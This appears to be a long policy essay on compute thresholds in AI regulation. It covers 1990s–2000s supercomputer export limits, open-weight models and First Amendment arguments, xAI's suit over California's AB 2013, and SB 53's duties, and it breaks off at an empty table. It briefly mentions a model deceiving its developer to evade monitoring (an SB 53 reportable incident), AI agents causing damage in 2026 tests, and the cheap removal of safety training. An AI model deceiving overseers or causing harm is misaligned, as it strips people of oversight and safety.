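The limit rose almost a thousandfold in a decade because ordinary computers kept reaching it. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit agency that works for Congress, explains how officials chose 28,000. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market chip was rated at between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers were about to sell a chip rated at 6,100, and a computer with four of them would reach about 24,000. The manufacturers also expected an eight-processor computer rated at 26,000 to be widely available early in 2001, so the administration set the limit just above that.

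The law also required the president to tell Congress about every military use that a higher limit would make possible, and how each would affect national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report discussed 22 such uses. An earlier government-sponsored study had listed 172 that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, including 47 on machines between 20,000 and 28,000. The administration was following the market and had not worked out what the new limit would let other countries do.

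That would have been hard to work out in any case. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat the often-cited example of the F-22 fighter, which engineers designed with a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2004, a new desktop computer had six to twelve times that rating. They add that physicists designed the first atomic weapons with slide rules, and that simulating nuclear explosions well requires data from real tests. A fast computer was useful for weapons work, but countries often lacked something else, such as test data.

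Officials could also raise the limit too soon. They justified the move to 190,000 MTOPS by predicting that ten companies would be selling servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors in early 2002. GAO checked with all ten for *Export Controls* (2002) and found that by May only one, Unisys, was making such a server. The prediction came from the computer industry, which had asked for a higher limit, and the Commerce Department had not done its own study of what foreign companies could supply.

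### Clusters

GAO's more damaging finding in December 2000 was that buyers could do without a fast computer by building a cluster, a group of ordinary computers joined by a network, with software that divides a large calculation among them and combines the results. People had already built clusters from readily available parts that reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. Twenty computers rated at 3,500 MTOPS each, far below the limit, would add up to that figure. GAO's report included photographs of a cluster at Clemson University in South Carolina and another at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

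Linking the computers added only 10 to 30% to their cost, according to an analysis by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. The laboratory said that ignoring clusters created "a false sense of security". GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective.

But clusters were less useful than their theoretical ratings suggested. Livermore estimated that they performed at most about a third as well as the best parallel computers of the time. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said that clusters were harder to operate than to build. Some calculations are hard to split among machines because each step needs the result of the one before. A cluster might also be too slow for battlefield work that needs immediate answers. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that clusters did not match stand-alone machines.

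GAO relied on that analysis in 2002, when it criticised raising the limit to 190,000 MTOPS for letting countries buy computers they had struggled to build themselves. That criticism is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of GAO's earlier verdict, because it implies that the old limit was still keeping useful computers from some countries. The limit probably made certain military work slower or more expensive without preventing countries from obtaining a large amount of computing power.

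MTOPS also measured single machines poorly. The rating depended heavily on processor speed and didn't account for how quickly the computer could fetch data from memory, so two machines with the same rating could differ in actual performance by a factor of two. Advisers to the Commerce Department considered counting processors instead, but experts couldn't agree on what a processor was. Others suggested controlling whichever machines ranked among the world's 500 fastest, so that the limit would move automatically.

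According to the agency's follow-up to its 2000 report, a panel of government and industry experts agreed on a simpler measure in 2004. It takes a machine's top speed at adding and multiplying 64-bit numbers and weights it by processor type. The weight is 0.3 for ordinary processors and 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a whole list of numbers at once. The result is in weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion operations per second). An international group of exporting countries adopted the measure in December 2005. The United States followed in February 2006, according to GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006). GAO also found that the president's report to Congress again fell short of what the law required. The new measure still rated one machine at a time, so it did not address clusters of uncontrolled machines.

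When the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to China in October 2022, it again used operations per second, but it also considered how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. That speed matters because developers train large models on clusters of chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections. A year later, the department rewrote the test so that slower connections no longer exempted a chip.

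American law has long used counts of operations, and presidents of both parties kept the MTOPS system. GAO, the Defense Science Board and CSIS wanted to abolish it. They complained that the number was outdated and easy to get around, which is different from objecting to the government counting arithmetic at all.

### A speed and a total

Andrew Ng's complaint about regulating a general tool fits the MTOPS limits better than it fits today's AI laws. The limits applied to a computer before anyone had used it, and from August 2000 the limit for a Tier 3 country became the same for civilian and military buyers. However, the Commerce Department separately listed foreign organisations that might divert goods to weapons of mass destruction, and exporters needed a licence to sell to them. By contrast, the number of operations in a training run measures what a particular developer has done or plans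 to do with its computers.

This difference also removes the loophole that GAO found, in which buyers could get around a speed limit on single machines by combining machines that were each below it. A threshold on total operations counts the work of every chip in the training run. A run reaches 10²⁶ operations whether it uses 10,000 chips that each perform 10²² or 1,000 chips that each perform 10²³. Using slower chips doesn't avoid the threshold either, since they take longer but perform the same number of operations. A computer rated at 28,000 MTOPS would need more than 100 million years to perform 10²⁶ operations alone, but any operations it contributed to a training run would still count toward the total.

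The total computation used to train a model is harder for an outsider to check than a computer's speed. An export official could rate a computer from its specifications before it left the factory. Nobody can inspect a chip and tell how many operations it will contribute to a model, so a regulator has to rely on the developer's records and plans, or on estimates. Developers may also try to divide one training effort into several and argue that the law should count each separately. The state laws partly address this by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total.

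Both kinds of limit become outdated as hardware improves. Better chips make 10²⁶ operations cheaper, so more companies can reach that total, much as desktop computers overtook the export limits of the 1990s. When those limits became outdated, American manufacturers needed permission to sell fairly ordinary computers to China or India until the president raised the limits. By contrast, an outdated state AI threshold means more companies have to publish short reports on their models and report serious incidents, but the fuller duties still apply only to those with revenue above $500 million.

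## Open model weights and freedom of speech

A company that runs a model on its own servers can still add a filter, cut off a customer or withdraw the model after release. The publisher of an open-weight model can't do any of this to copies that other people have downloaded, and those people can modify the model and pass it on without telling anyone. A law that holds developers responsible for what their models do therefore worries open-weight publishers more than companies that host their own models.

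This worry drove much of the opposition to SB 1047. In September 2024, an *Open Letter* (2024) from researchers, founders and investors asked Governor Newsom to veto the bill, arguing that it would "stifle open-source AI development" and discourage investment. By mid-September, 228 people had signed, including Yann LeCun, the Berkeley computer scientists Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, and two partners at Andreessen Horowitz.

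The letter is short and doesn't mention mathematics or free speech. Some signatories added more detailed comments. Siddhartha Jain, a researcher at Nvidia, wrote that the open-source community relies on models that big organisations train, and that the bill would make it "far too risky" for them to release the weights. Jeffrey Quesnelle, the founder of Nous Research, recalled the encryption controls of the 1990s and said his company had begun moving its offices out of California. One signatory, arguing that people overestimate AI, wrote that it is "math and statistics" at its core.

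Jain's comment is the most useful of these because Scott Wiener's defence, that the threshold exempted most developers, doesn't answer it. A small developer that never uses close to 10²⁶ operations to train a model is still harmed if the company whose model it builds on stops publishing its weights. It is unknown whether companies would have stopped, since the bill never took effect.

Civil-liberties groups had raised the free-speech argument earlier that year. Biden's executive order prompted the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, to ask for comments on open-weight models. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, led a joint comment that Rozenshtein describes. Its signatories were concerned by reports that the Commerce Department might put export controls on some AI systems.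 They cited the cases on source code and warned that courts might find that such controls violated the First Amendment and would "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". The agency's report that July, which Ben Buchanan later mentioned, recommended monitoring the risks instead.

Hugging Face, whose website hosts many of the world's open-weight models, has argued that each party's duties should depend on its role. In July 2023 it joined GitHub, Creative Commons and others in a paper on the EU's draft AI Act. They asked legislators to clarify that sharing AI components in a public repository doesn't in itself subject people to the Act's duties, and to keep the rules for large general models proportionate. This position is compatible with duties on companies that train very large models.

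### Who answers for a modified copy

SB 1047 assigned responsibility for a fine-tuned model according to how much computation the fine-tuning used. A company that passed the bill's fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations became a developer with its own duties. Below that threshold, the original developer's duty of reasonable care still covered what the modified copy might do. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere.

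Removing a model's safety training costs very little. Someone who did it for a few hundred dollars would have stayed far below the limit, so the original developer would have remained responsible for the modification that people fear most. Defenders of the bill could say that this was right, since only the original developer can decide whether to publish the weights. Open-weight publishers saw it as having to answer for the foreseeable acts of strangers.

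Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train the model on another 5.2 trillion tokens. An enthusiast who fine-tunes the whole model on a billion tokens uses about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a five-thousandth of the threshold.

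For a model trained with exactly 10²⁶ operations, the European and Californian limits would have been almost the same. For a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶, the European limit rises to about 1.7 × 10²⁶, while SB 1047's would not have changed. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to use a third of the original model's training compute.

The AI Act also exempts open-source developers from some of the paperwork it requires for general-purpose models, unless the model poses systemic risk. In that case, the developer must assess and reduce the model's risks, presumably including the risk that someone will download it and remove its safeguards.

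The later laws in California, New York and Illinois largely avoid the problem because they create no new liability for what users do. Injured people could still try to sue under ordinary negligence law.

### Whether weights are speech

Bernstein, Junger and Corley all published code, so it is natural for open-source advocates to turn to their cases. But the constitutional argument against a compute threshold needs several steps:

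1. Model weights express something, or carry expression.
2. So the First Amendment protects the people who create and publish them.
3. A law that applies to models above a certain size targets that expression, and doesn't merely affect it while regulating something else.
4. Such a law has to pass strict scrutiny, which means that the government needs a compelling reason and may restrict speech no more than that reason requires.
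5. Duties based on a count of operations would fail this test.

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, rejects the first step. He thinks source code received protection because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, and nobody uses weights that way. He prints the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer can't say what the weights mean without running the model or analysing it with other software. He groups weights with object code, as instructions that make a machine act.

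Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights might be protected as scientific data, since people can't read raw data such as a seismograph's output either. He answers that people mostly use weights to run a model and seldom to study the world. He also allows two exceptions. Restricting weights might violate the rights of people who want to use the model, although most users access models through the cloud and don't need a copy of the weights. And someone might post weights as a protest against regulation, in which case the government would have to meet roughly the intermediate standard.

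Two months later he joined two other law professors to defend SB 1047 as it then stood. In *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) add that no human writes the weights either, since training produces them. They apply a test the Supreme Court has used for expressive conduct, such as displaying an altered flag. Under that test, someone must have meant to convey a particular message, and the audience must have been likely to understand it. They think weights fail both parts.

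If a court disagrees, they expect it to apply intermediate scrutiny, because the bill restricted weights for what the weights enable people to do. That test requires an important government interest, and they think preventing mass casualties plainly is one. They compare the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though protesters can't burn effigies while the ban lasts. They say some versions of the bill might fail, such as one under which officials rejected every safety certificate without reading it. The three disagree about whether the bill was good policy, which makes their agreement on the law more persuasive.

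Michel Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He divides what is called "code" in an AI system into algorithms, which carry out steps, and weights, which are the data that the algorithms work on. He is willing to treat most algorithms as instructions and give them the weaker protection. He regards a language model's weights as more like a book, because they represent a body of human writing and people made many subtle choices about what went into it.

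Paradis relies mainly on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a July 2024 Supreme Court decision about how social media companies select posts. The majority wrote that presenting "a curated compilation of speech originally created by others" is itself expressive. Paradis sees no principled reason to treat the choice of texts for training a model differently. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained only on MSNBC's, and he notes that the Chinese government audits training data for this reason. His argument covers only language models and leaves aside those trained on protein structures or moves in the game of Go.

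### Images, music and object code

Paradis uses digital pictures to rebut his opponents' argument that a file loses protection as speech merely because a machine made it and no human can read it. A photographer doesn't write the bytes of a compressed image and couldn't read them. Software produces them by describing small squares of the picture as mixtures of standard patterns and discarding fine detail. Yet a law against publishing photographs of the police would restrict speech even if it mentioned only the files.

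But someone who opens the image sees almost exactly the picture the photographer took, while running a language model doesn't give back the collection its developer curated. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B take up about 810 gigabytes. Its 15.6 trillion tokens of training text, at roughly four bytes each, would take up about 62 terabytes, or 77 times as much. Models memorise some passages, but nobody could recover most of the text from the weights. The output depends on the user's question and is often text that nobody has written before.

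Paradis concedes that weights abstract their source far more than a compressed file does, but asks why this should matter. One answer is that the platforms in *Moody* showed readers other people's posts, whereas a model mostly doesn't show anyone the texts it learned from. His Fox News example is stronger. A developer that trains a model to have a political outlook is expressing something through it, and a law against that outlook would be censorship. Salib and colleagues agree with him this far, since they would strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government.

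The test about particular messages doesn't fit music well, since the First Amendment protects a string quartet even though it has no message that anyone could put into words. The Supreme Court said in a 1995 case about a parade that requiring a particular message would exclude Jackson Pollock's paintings and Arnold Schoenberg's music. So weights don't lose protection merely because they contain no definite statement. But people who listen to music hear what the composer wanted them to hear, whereas nobody experiences the weights, and no developer has composed the millions of conversations that they will produce.

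Object code is the closest comparison to model weights, and it supports arguments on both sides. Rozenshtein groups weights with object code because almost nobody reads either. But he also points out that the government could not ban the sale of a video game, even though games are sold as object code. The protection comes from what the player sees and hears. A program for unlocking DVDs can also be object code, and in Corley's case the court let the government restrict such a program because of what it did.

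Weights can fit either description, depending on why a government restricts them. They resemble the video game if the government objects to the model's opinions. If the concern is that the model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the DVD program is the better comparison, though imperfect because the guidance would consist of words.

In *Securing the Weights*, a paper published by the University of Illinois, Trevino and Nikolich (2026) side with Rozenshtein. They argue that distributing weights is conduct, because weights are mainly functional and people don't communicate through them. They accept that users may have a right to receive a model's outputs but would not extend that right to the model itself. They also cite security research that treats weights as valuable assets that thieves might steal. The risk of theft is a good reason to guard weights, but it doesn't distinguish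 them from speech, since thieves can steal an unpublished novel too.

In *AI + 1A* (2026), Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, starts from a model's outputs. He relies on Supreme Court decisions that protect people's right to receive information, even Communist propaganda from abroad. In his view, text matters for its effect on the reader, whoever or whatever produced it. He also argues, much as Paradis does, that a company exercises editorial control when it selects training data and decides what a model should refuse. By that reasoning, a duty of care over a model's outputs would require the company to censor them.

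Courts have not yet adopted this view. In a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined in 2025 to treat a chatbot's words as protected speech at that stage of the case, and the parties later settled. Barthold thinks the judge was plainly wrong. Judges have also hesitated to treat algorithmic curation as protected speech. In August 2026 a federal judge in California told Meta, Google and TikTok that algorithms for predicting what users will find interesting aren't protected speech, according to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*.

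Barthold's paper lists "it's all just math!" among the bad arguments for regulating AI, not against it. People who make this argument use it to deny that AI outputs are speech. The phrase does seem to suit supporters of regulation better, because a company that tells a court its model is nothing but arithmetic will find it harder to argue that the model is also a carefully edited work of expression.

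### What a limit on size singles out

Even if weights are speech, as Paradis argues, a law about the size of language models would not necessarily face strict scrutiny. Paradis concludes that it would by comparing it to a law about the resolution of images or the tone of a piece of music. But courts usually reserve strict scrutiny for laws that depend on what someone is saying. A city can limit how loud a concert is without favouring any kind of song, and such a limit faces only intermediate scrutiny.

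A threshold of 10²⁶ operations looks neutral in this sense. If one developer trained a model on Fox News transcripts and another trained an equally large model on MSNBC transcripts, the law would treat them the same. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court accepted that cable companies exercise editorial judgement when they choose channels. It still applied intermediate scrutiny to a law that made them carry local stations, because the law didn't depend on programme content.

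Paradis's conclusion would be more convincing for a law whose duties depend on what a model tells people. SB 1047 came close to being such a law, because its ban on release depended partly on whether the model would help someone make a weapon, which it could do by giving written instructions. A court could call that a restriction on content. Salib and colleagues reply that the Supreme Court has allowed limits on some very dangerous speech, including speech that assists foreign terrorists. Paradis likewise says that a law can survive strict scrutiny in national security cases, and that laws against generating instructions for murder or drug-making would have legal support.

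The two sides disagree more about the theory than about the result. Paradis would let governments regulate dangerous uses and capabilities but require them to justify rules based on size. His opponents would uphold both kinds of rule unless officials used them as a pretext.

### xAI's case against a disclosure law

No court appears to have ruled on whether a compute threshold is constitutional. The closest pending case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, such as where the data came from, whether it includes copyrighted material and when the developer collected it.

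AB 2013 has no compute threshold, so it can cover small developers that a threshold would exempt. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the law applies to individuals as well as companies, covers free models and has no general exemption for open weights. Fine-tuning can count as a substantial modification, so someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model at home and offers the result to Californians may have to publish a summary of the training data. SB 53, which has a compute threshold, would not apply to that person.

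Elon Musk's xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the first deadline. It argues that California is forcing it to speak, that the summaries would reveal trade secrets and that the law is too vague. In its January motion, xAI (2026) challenged the law under the First Amendment only as applied to itself, so it could win that claim without voiding the law for everyone. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, called the law modest on its face but thought the suit worth following for the constitutional arguments it previewed.

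Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning. He found that the law probably concerns commercial speech, because it gives people information they can use when choosing a model. Someone with a medical question might want to know whether a model was trained on medical data. xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' opinions, but Bernal found nothing in the statute to support this.

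Commercial speech gets less protection than political speech, so Bernal applied an intermediate test, under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. He considered an easier test, which courts use when the government makes advertisers add plain facts to avoid misleading people, but noted that the Supreme Court has rarely used it for anything else. xAI did not show that it would probably win, but Bernal wrote that it had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", since later evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers. He also thought the law was probably clear enough, given its list of topics.

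xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November. Bernal has paused his own proceedings until it does, and the law remains in effect. The appeal concerns only whether to block the law against xAI for now, so the constitutional question could stay open even after the ruling.

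The parties disagree most about how strictly the court should examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny. In a brief summarised in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the Knight Institute asks for a relaxed standard for laws that make companies disclose accurate information about their products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that California and a group supporting it want a similarly lenient test. A broad ruling for xAI could endanger the disclosure rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's law. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer for the supporting group, told Transformer that he expected the judges to lean towards California.

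In April 2026 xAI also challenged Colorado's AI Act, again claiming that the state was compelling it to speak, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. That law covers AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring, and has no compute threshold either.

### Disclosure, release and training

xAI's argument doesn't depend on whether weights are speech. The speech at issue is the summary that the company has to write, and a steelmaker could make the same complaint about a report on its furnaces. The trigger hardly matters either. If California may not make a company publish a safety framework, it would gain nothing by using revenue instead of operations to decide which companies must do so.

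AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that the three state threshold laws also mainly require disclosure. A duty to tell a state agency that a model has injured someone is easier to defend than a duty to publish how a company judges catastrophic risk. Injury reports resemble the accident reports that many industries already file. A published account of catastrophic risk requires more opinion and is less obviously meant for customers, so Bernal's reasoning about consumer choice fits it less well.

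Two other Ninth Circuit rulings suggest that this difference could matter. In 2024 the court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. On 9 November 2026 it ruled on the state's climate disclosure laws. The judges had concentrated on the First Amendment in that appeal, according to JD Supra's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights*. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that California may make companies report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but for now may not make them report indirect emissions or climate-related financial risk. Like a report on financial risk, a safety framework describes a company's judgement about what might go wrong.

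A limit on releasing weights raises the question that Rozenshtein and Paradis disagree about. SB 1047 required no licence to publish, but developers had to judge the risk themselves, and the attorney general could sue those who judged badly. Open-source advocates could compare this to *Smith v. California* (1959), one of the decisions that Barthold relies on. In that case, the Supreme Court reversed a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction under a law against keeping obscene books in a shop, which applied even if the seller did not know what was in them. The Court reasoned that booksellers would stock only the books they had inspected, and the public would lose access to lawful books that had not been inspected.

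The open letter's signatories similarly feared that publishers would hold back harmless models to avoid liability for a harmful use. The comparison is a stronger objection to SB 1047's early drafts than to the final text, which required only reasonable care. It also assumes that weights are like books. Courts may not have to decide that soon, because none of the three state laws now in force or about to take effect lets an official stop a release because a model is dangerous.

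Legal duties that apply during training have the least to do with speech, because the company is not yet communicating with anyone. A requirement to protect the weights from theft also doesn't affect the model's output. Barthold, who opposes most regulation of AI outputs, accepts that states may regulate a developer's cybersecurity and energy use. Whether the Constitution protects a right to run computations is a separate question from freedom of speech.

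Critics of compute thresholds have one good precedent. Minnesota once taxed the paper and ink that publications used but exempted the first $100,000 worth each year, so only a handful of large newspapers paid. The Supreme Court struck down the tax in 1983. The tax burdened speech because newspapers can't print without paper and ink, and the Court distrusted a tax that fell on so few of them. A compute threshold also singles out a few companies by how much of an input they use. If courts come to see language models as works of expression, developers will surely cite this case.

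The defenders' best answer is that the state's reasons differ from Minnesota's. Minnesota wanted money, which it could have raised by taxing businesses generally. A state that worries about what only the largest models can do has a reason to single out their developers, provided it can show that larger models are more dangerous. It would need evidence of this even under intermediate scrutiny.

The filing rules in New York and Illinois may be more vulnerable to a free-speech challenge than they look. They cover releases as well as training, so a large developer that published weights without a current disclosure statement on file would break the law. In *Thomas v. Collins* (1945), which Barthold also discusses, Texas had required union organisers to register before they recruited members. Registration was little more than a formality, but the Supreme Court still overturned the conviction of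 an organiser who gave a speech without registering. An open-weight publisher could use that case only if a court first accepted that publishing weights is speech. When applied to training alone, the filing requirement looks much more like ordinary business registration.

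## The reply that thresholds regulate large-scale training

In the United States, anyone who drives a truck with a weight rating of 26,001 pounds or more needs a commercial driver's licence. The weight triggers the rule, but the conduct it regulates is driving. Drivers must pass a skills test and can lose the licence for driving drunk. Federal law also bans most trucks heavier than 80,000 pounds from interstate highways. That rule uses weight as a cap, and one has to read each rule to find out whether its weight figure is a trigger or a cap.

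Defenders of compute thresholds say that 10²⁶ operations works like the 26,001-pound threshold. It identifies companies that train very large models, and the law then sets rules for how those companies handle the risks. If they are right, the threshold triggers obligations rather than capping computation, and Ben Horowitz is wrong to complain about limits on "how much math you're allowed to do."

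### The duties, clause by clause

The figure 10²⁶ appears only once in SB 53, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), in the definition of a "frontier model" that comes before the duties. A large frontier developer must cover ten topics in its published safety framework, including how it tests for capabilities that could lead to a catastrophe, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased weights. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

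When it releases a model, the company must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outsiders took part in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally.

All frontier developers must report four kinds of incident. Three involve actual harm: unauthorized access to model weights that leads to injury or death, loss of control of a model that leads to injury or death, and a catastrophic risk that comes true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Developers also may not punish safety staff for reporting serious dangers to the authorities.

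These clauses do not require a company to perform particular calculations or to stop at a particular point. A developer that meets its reporting duties can continue to 10²⁸ operations without asking the state for permission.

SB 53 comes closest to restricting training by requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company's framework said it would stop training any model that passed a certain test of weapon-making skill, and the company kept training one that did, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company would have chosen that rule and could have changed it, and the rule would depend on what the model can do, regardless of how many operations its training took.

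The EU's duties go further. According to Heim and Koessler, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold or it becomes clear that the model will. *Article 55* of the AI Act then requires the provider to test the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, and to reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. A regulator could rely on the word "development" to demand changes in how a company trains, such as better security around the computers. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, according to its *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can fine companies and have a model withdrawn from the European market. However, the Act sets no maximum size for a training run.

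"Regulating large-scale training" is a slightly loose description, at least of SB 53. Training a very large model brings a company under the California law, but the duties mostly concern what the company publishes, how it manages risk and what it does when something goes wrong.

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's law determines which companies must publish documents. If the state replaced it with a roughly equivalent amount of money spent on computing, nearly the same companies would have to publish the same documents. Horowitz's description would be accurate if the state kept the threshold but replaced the duties with a ban on further training, because the law would then cap computation.

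### How much computing it takes

Most large models are trained on GPUs, or graphics processing units, the family of chips to which Nvidia's A100 belongs. Data centres commonly install them eight to a machine. Nvidia's H100, the successor to the A100, has a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and in a large training run it might achieve 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so one machine performs

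8 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²³ FLOP a year.

Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP therefore takes a thousand such machines running for a year. Renting their 8,000 GPUs for that long, about 70 million GPU-hours, would cost roughly $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

Heim and Koessler estimated the cost at $70 million in 2024. They assumed a price of $1.80 an hour, which they called optimistic, and their total implies that each H100 achieves about 70% of its top speed. Meta reported around 40% for Llama 3.1 405B, so the higher estimate is probably closer for a run on these chips. Both estimates leave out salaries and the cost of failed experiments.

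A start-up that rents one eight-GPU machine for a month pays about $12,000 and performs about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is less than a ten-thousandth of the American threshold. A hobbyist with a top gaming card would need about 50,000 years to reach the threshold. These laws don't apply to people doing mathematics at their desks, or to almost anyone who trains models.

But the number of companies above each threshold has grown. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU, Inflection-2, whose developer had officially reported passing 10²⁵ FLOP. They knew of a few others, such as GPT-4, that outsiders estimated to be above it, and of none officially reported above 10²⁶. That December, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described the developers of models with systemic risk as "a handful of companies". By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified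 more than 30 models above 10²⁵.

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so exact figures for late 2026 are hard to give. Epoch estimates that xAI had passed 10²⁶ operations by early 2025. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have very probably passed it too, and some Chinese developers may have. The American threshold therefore still seems to cover only a small group of very rich companies, while the European one covers a larger and more varied group.

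The falling price of computing power will weaken the claim that large-scale training is rare. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys on AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that costs $140 million today would cost about $14 million in seven years. More companies would then have to publish the short reports that SB 53 requires of every frontier developer, although the law's fuller duties would still apply only to those with more than $500 million in revenue.

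### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, who make the most careful case for using compute as a trigger, want it to serve only as an "initial filter" that picks out models worth a closer look. The safety measures a company must take for a particular model should then depend, they argue, on better evidence, such as tests of what the model can do.

Defenders of compute thresholds think training compute works well as a first filter because it is easy to apply and available early. Developers plan large training runs in detail because so much money is at stake, so they can estimate the total compute before they start. Regulators can then require strong security during training, when a thief might already steal a half-finished model. Tests of the model's abilities come too late for that, since there is nothing to test until training is under way.

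Outsiders can check the figure too. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the training data or the model's design. Otherwise, the only evidence of a training run's size would come from the developer. Because compute is expensive, a company that crosses a high threshold can also usually afford to write a safety report.

The strictness of a duty should match the quality of the measure that triggers it. A crude measure should trigger only light duties, or precautions that a company can drop if tests show they are unnecessary. The EU Act provides such an exit by letting a provider argue that its model poses no systemic risk. California's SB 53 does not, so the developer of a demonstrably harmless frontier model must keep filing reports. This is a small fault while the duties are light, but it would become a serious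 one if California made them heavier.

Heim and Koessler point to similar filters elsewhere. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. The EU chose a number that anyone could apply and that captured the platforms with the widest reach, though a platform with 44 million users isn't necessarily safer than one with 45 million.

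They also would not base most AI law on compute. Hiring software can discriminate, and a company can infringe copyright, with a model of any size. On those subjects, their position is close to that of Andrew Ng, who prefers rules about applications.

### Wiener's letter and Aguirre's reply

Scott Wiener relied on the same distinction when he defended SB 1047 in July 2024. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) told Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator that no developer would need a government licence or other official approval before it trained a model or made one public, and that the bill did not ban models above a certain size. He added that the big laboratories had already publicly promised to do the safety testing it required.

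Y Combinator had warned that courts could apply the bill to ordinary software such as Google's search algorithm. Wiener answered that the bill's two numerical tests, 10²⁶ operations and $100 million, made this very unlikely. Numerical tests like these set a definite limit on what a law covers, which a phrase like "advanced AI" doesn't.

His remark about licences was literally true but omitted a similar requirement. Two weeks earlier, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had analysed the bill with its proposed amendments. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the committee's analysis, supports his claim that the bill created no state licensing regime. But it also lists a requirement, starting in 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from a state-accredited auditor before using a covered model or making it available. A developer that no auditor would certify could not have lawfully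 released its model, so a critic could fairly have called the certificate a licence in effect, even though the auditor would have been a private firm. The final bill kept yearly audits but dropped the certificate.

Wiener was right that SB 1047 regulated conduct and did not cap computation. But that conduct included releasing models, which the bill could have stopped. SB 53, which California enacted, cannot stop a release, so the defenders' reply works much better for that law than for SB 1047, the bill that started the argument.

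Anthony Aguirre answered a different complaint, that the thresholds are too crude. He told the Associated Press that it was fair to call them imprecise, since they don't capture exactly what their supporters want. But he thought it a "poor argument" to conclude that governments should do nothing and hope for the best.

That is a fair answer to anyone who wants no rules at all. Speed limits are crude too, since a good driver at 80 miles an hour can be safer than a bad one at 50, but few people would abolish them for that reason. Ng and Jeremy Howard, however, want rules on high-risk uses instead of thresholds. To answer them, Aguirre would have to show that a threshold adds something to rules on uses. The best evidence that it does is harm that occurs before there is any product, such as the damage AI agents did during tests in the summer of 2026.

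### Weather, proteins and many small runs

If the laws are about large-scale training of AI models, they shouldn't apply to other enormous computations. The table shows how three of the laws apply to cases in which someone performs slightly more than 10²⁶ operations in total, at a cost of about $140 million.

| Case | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
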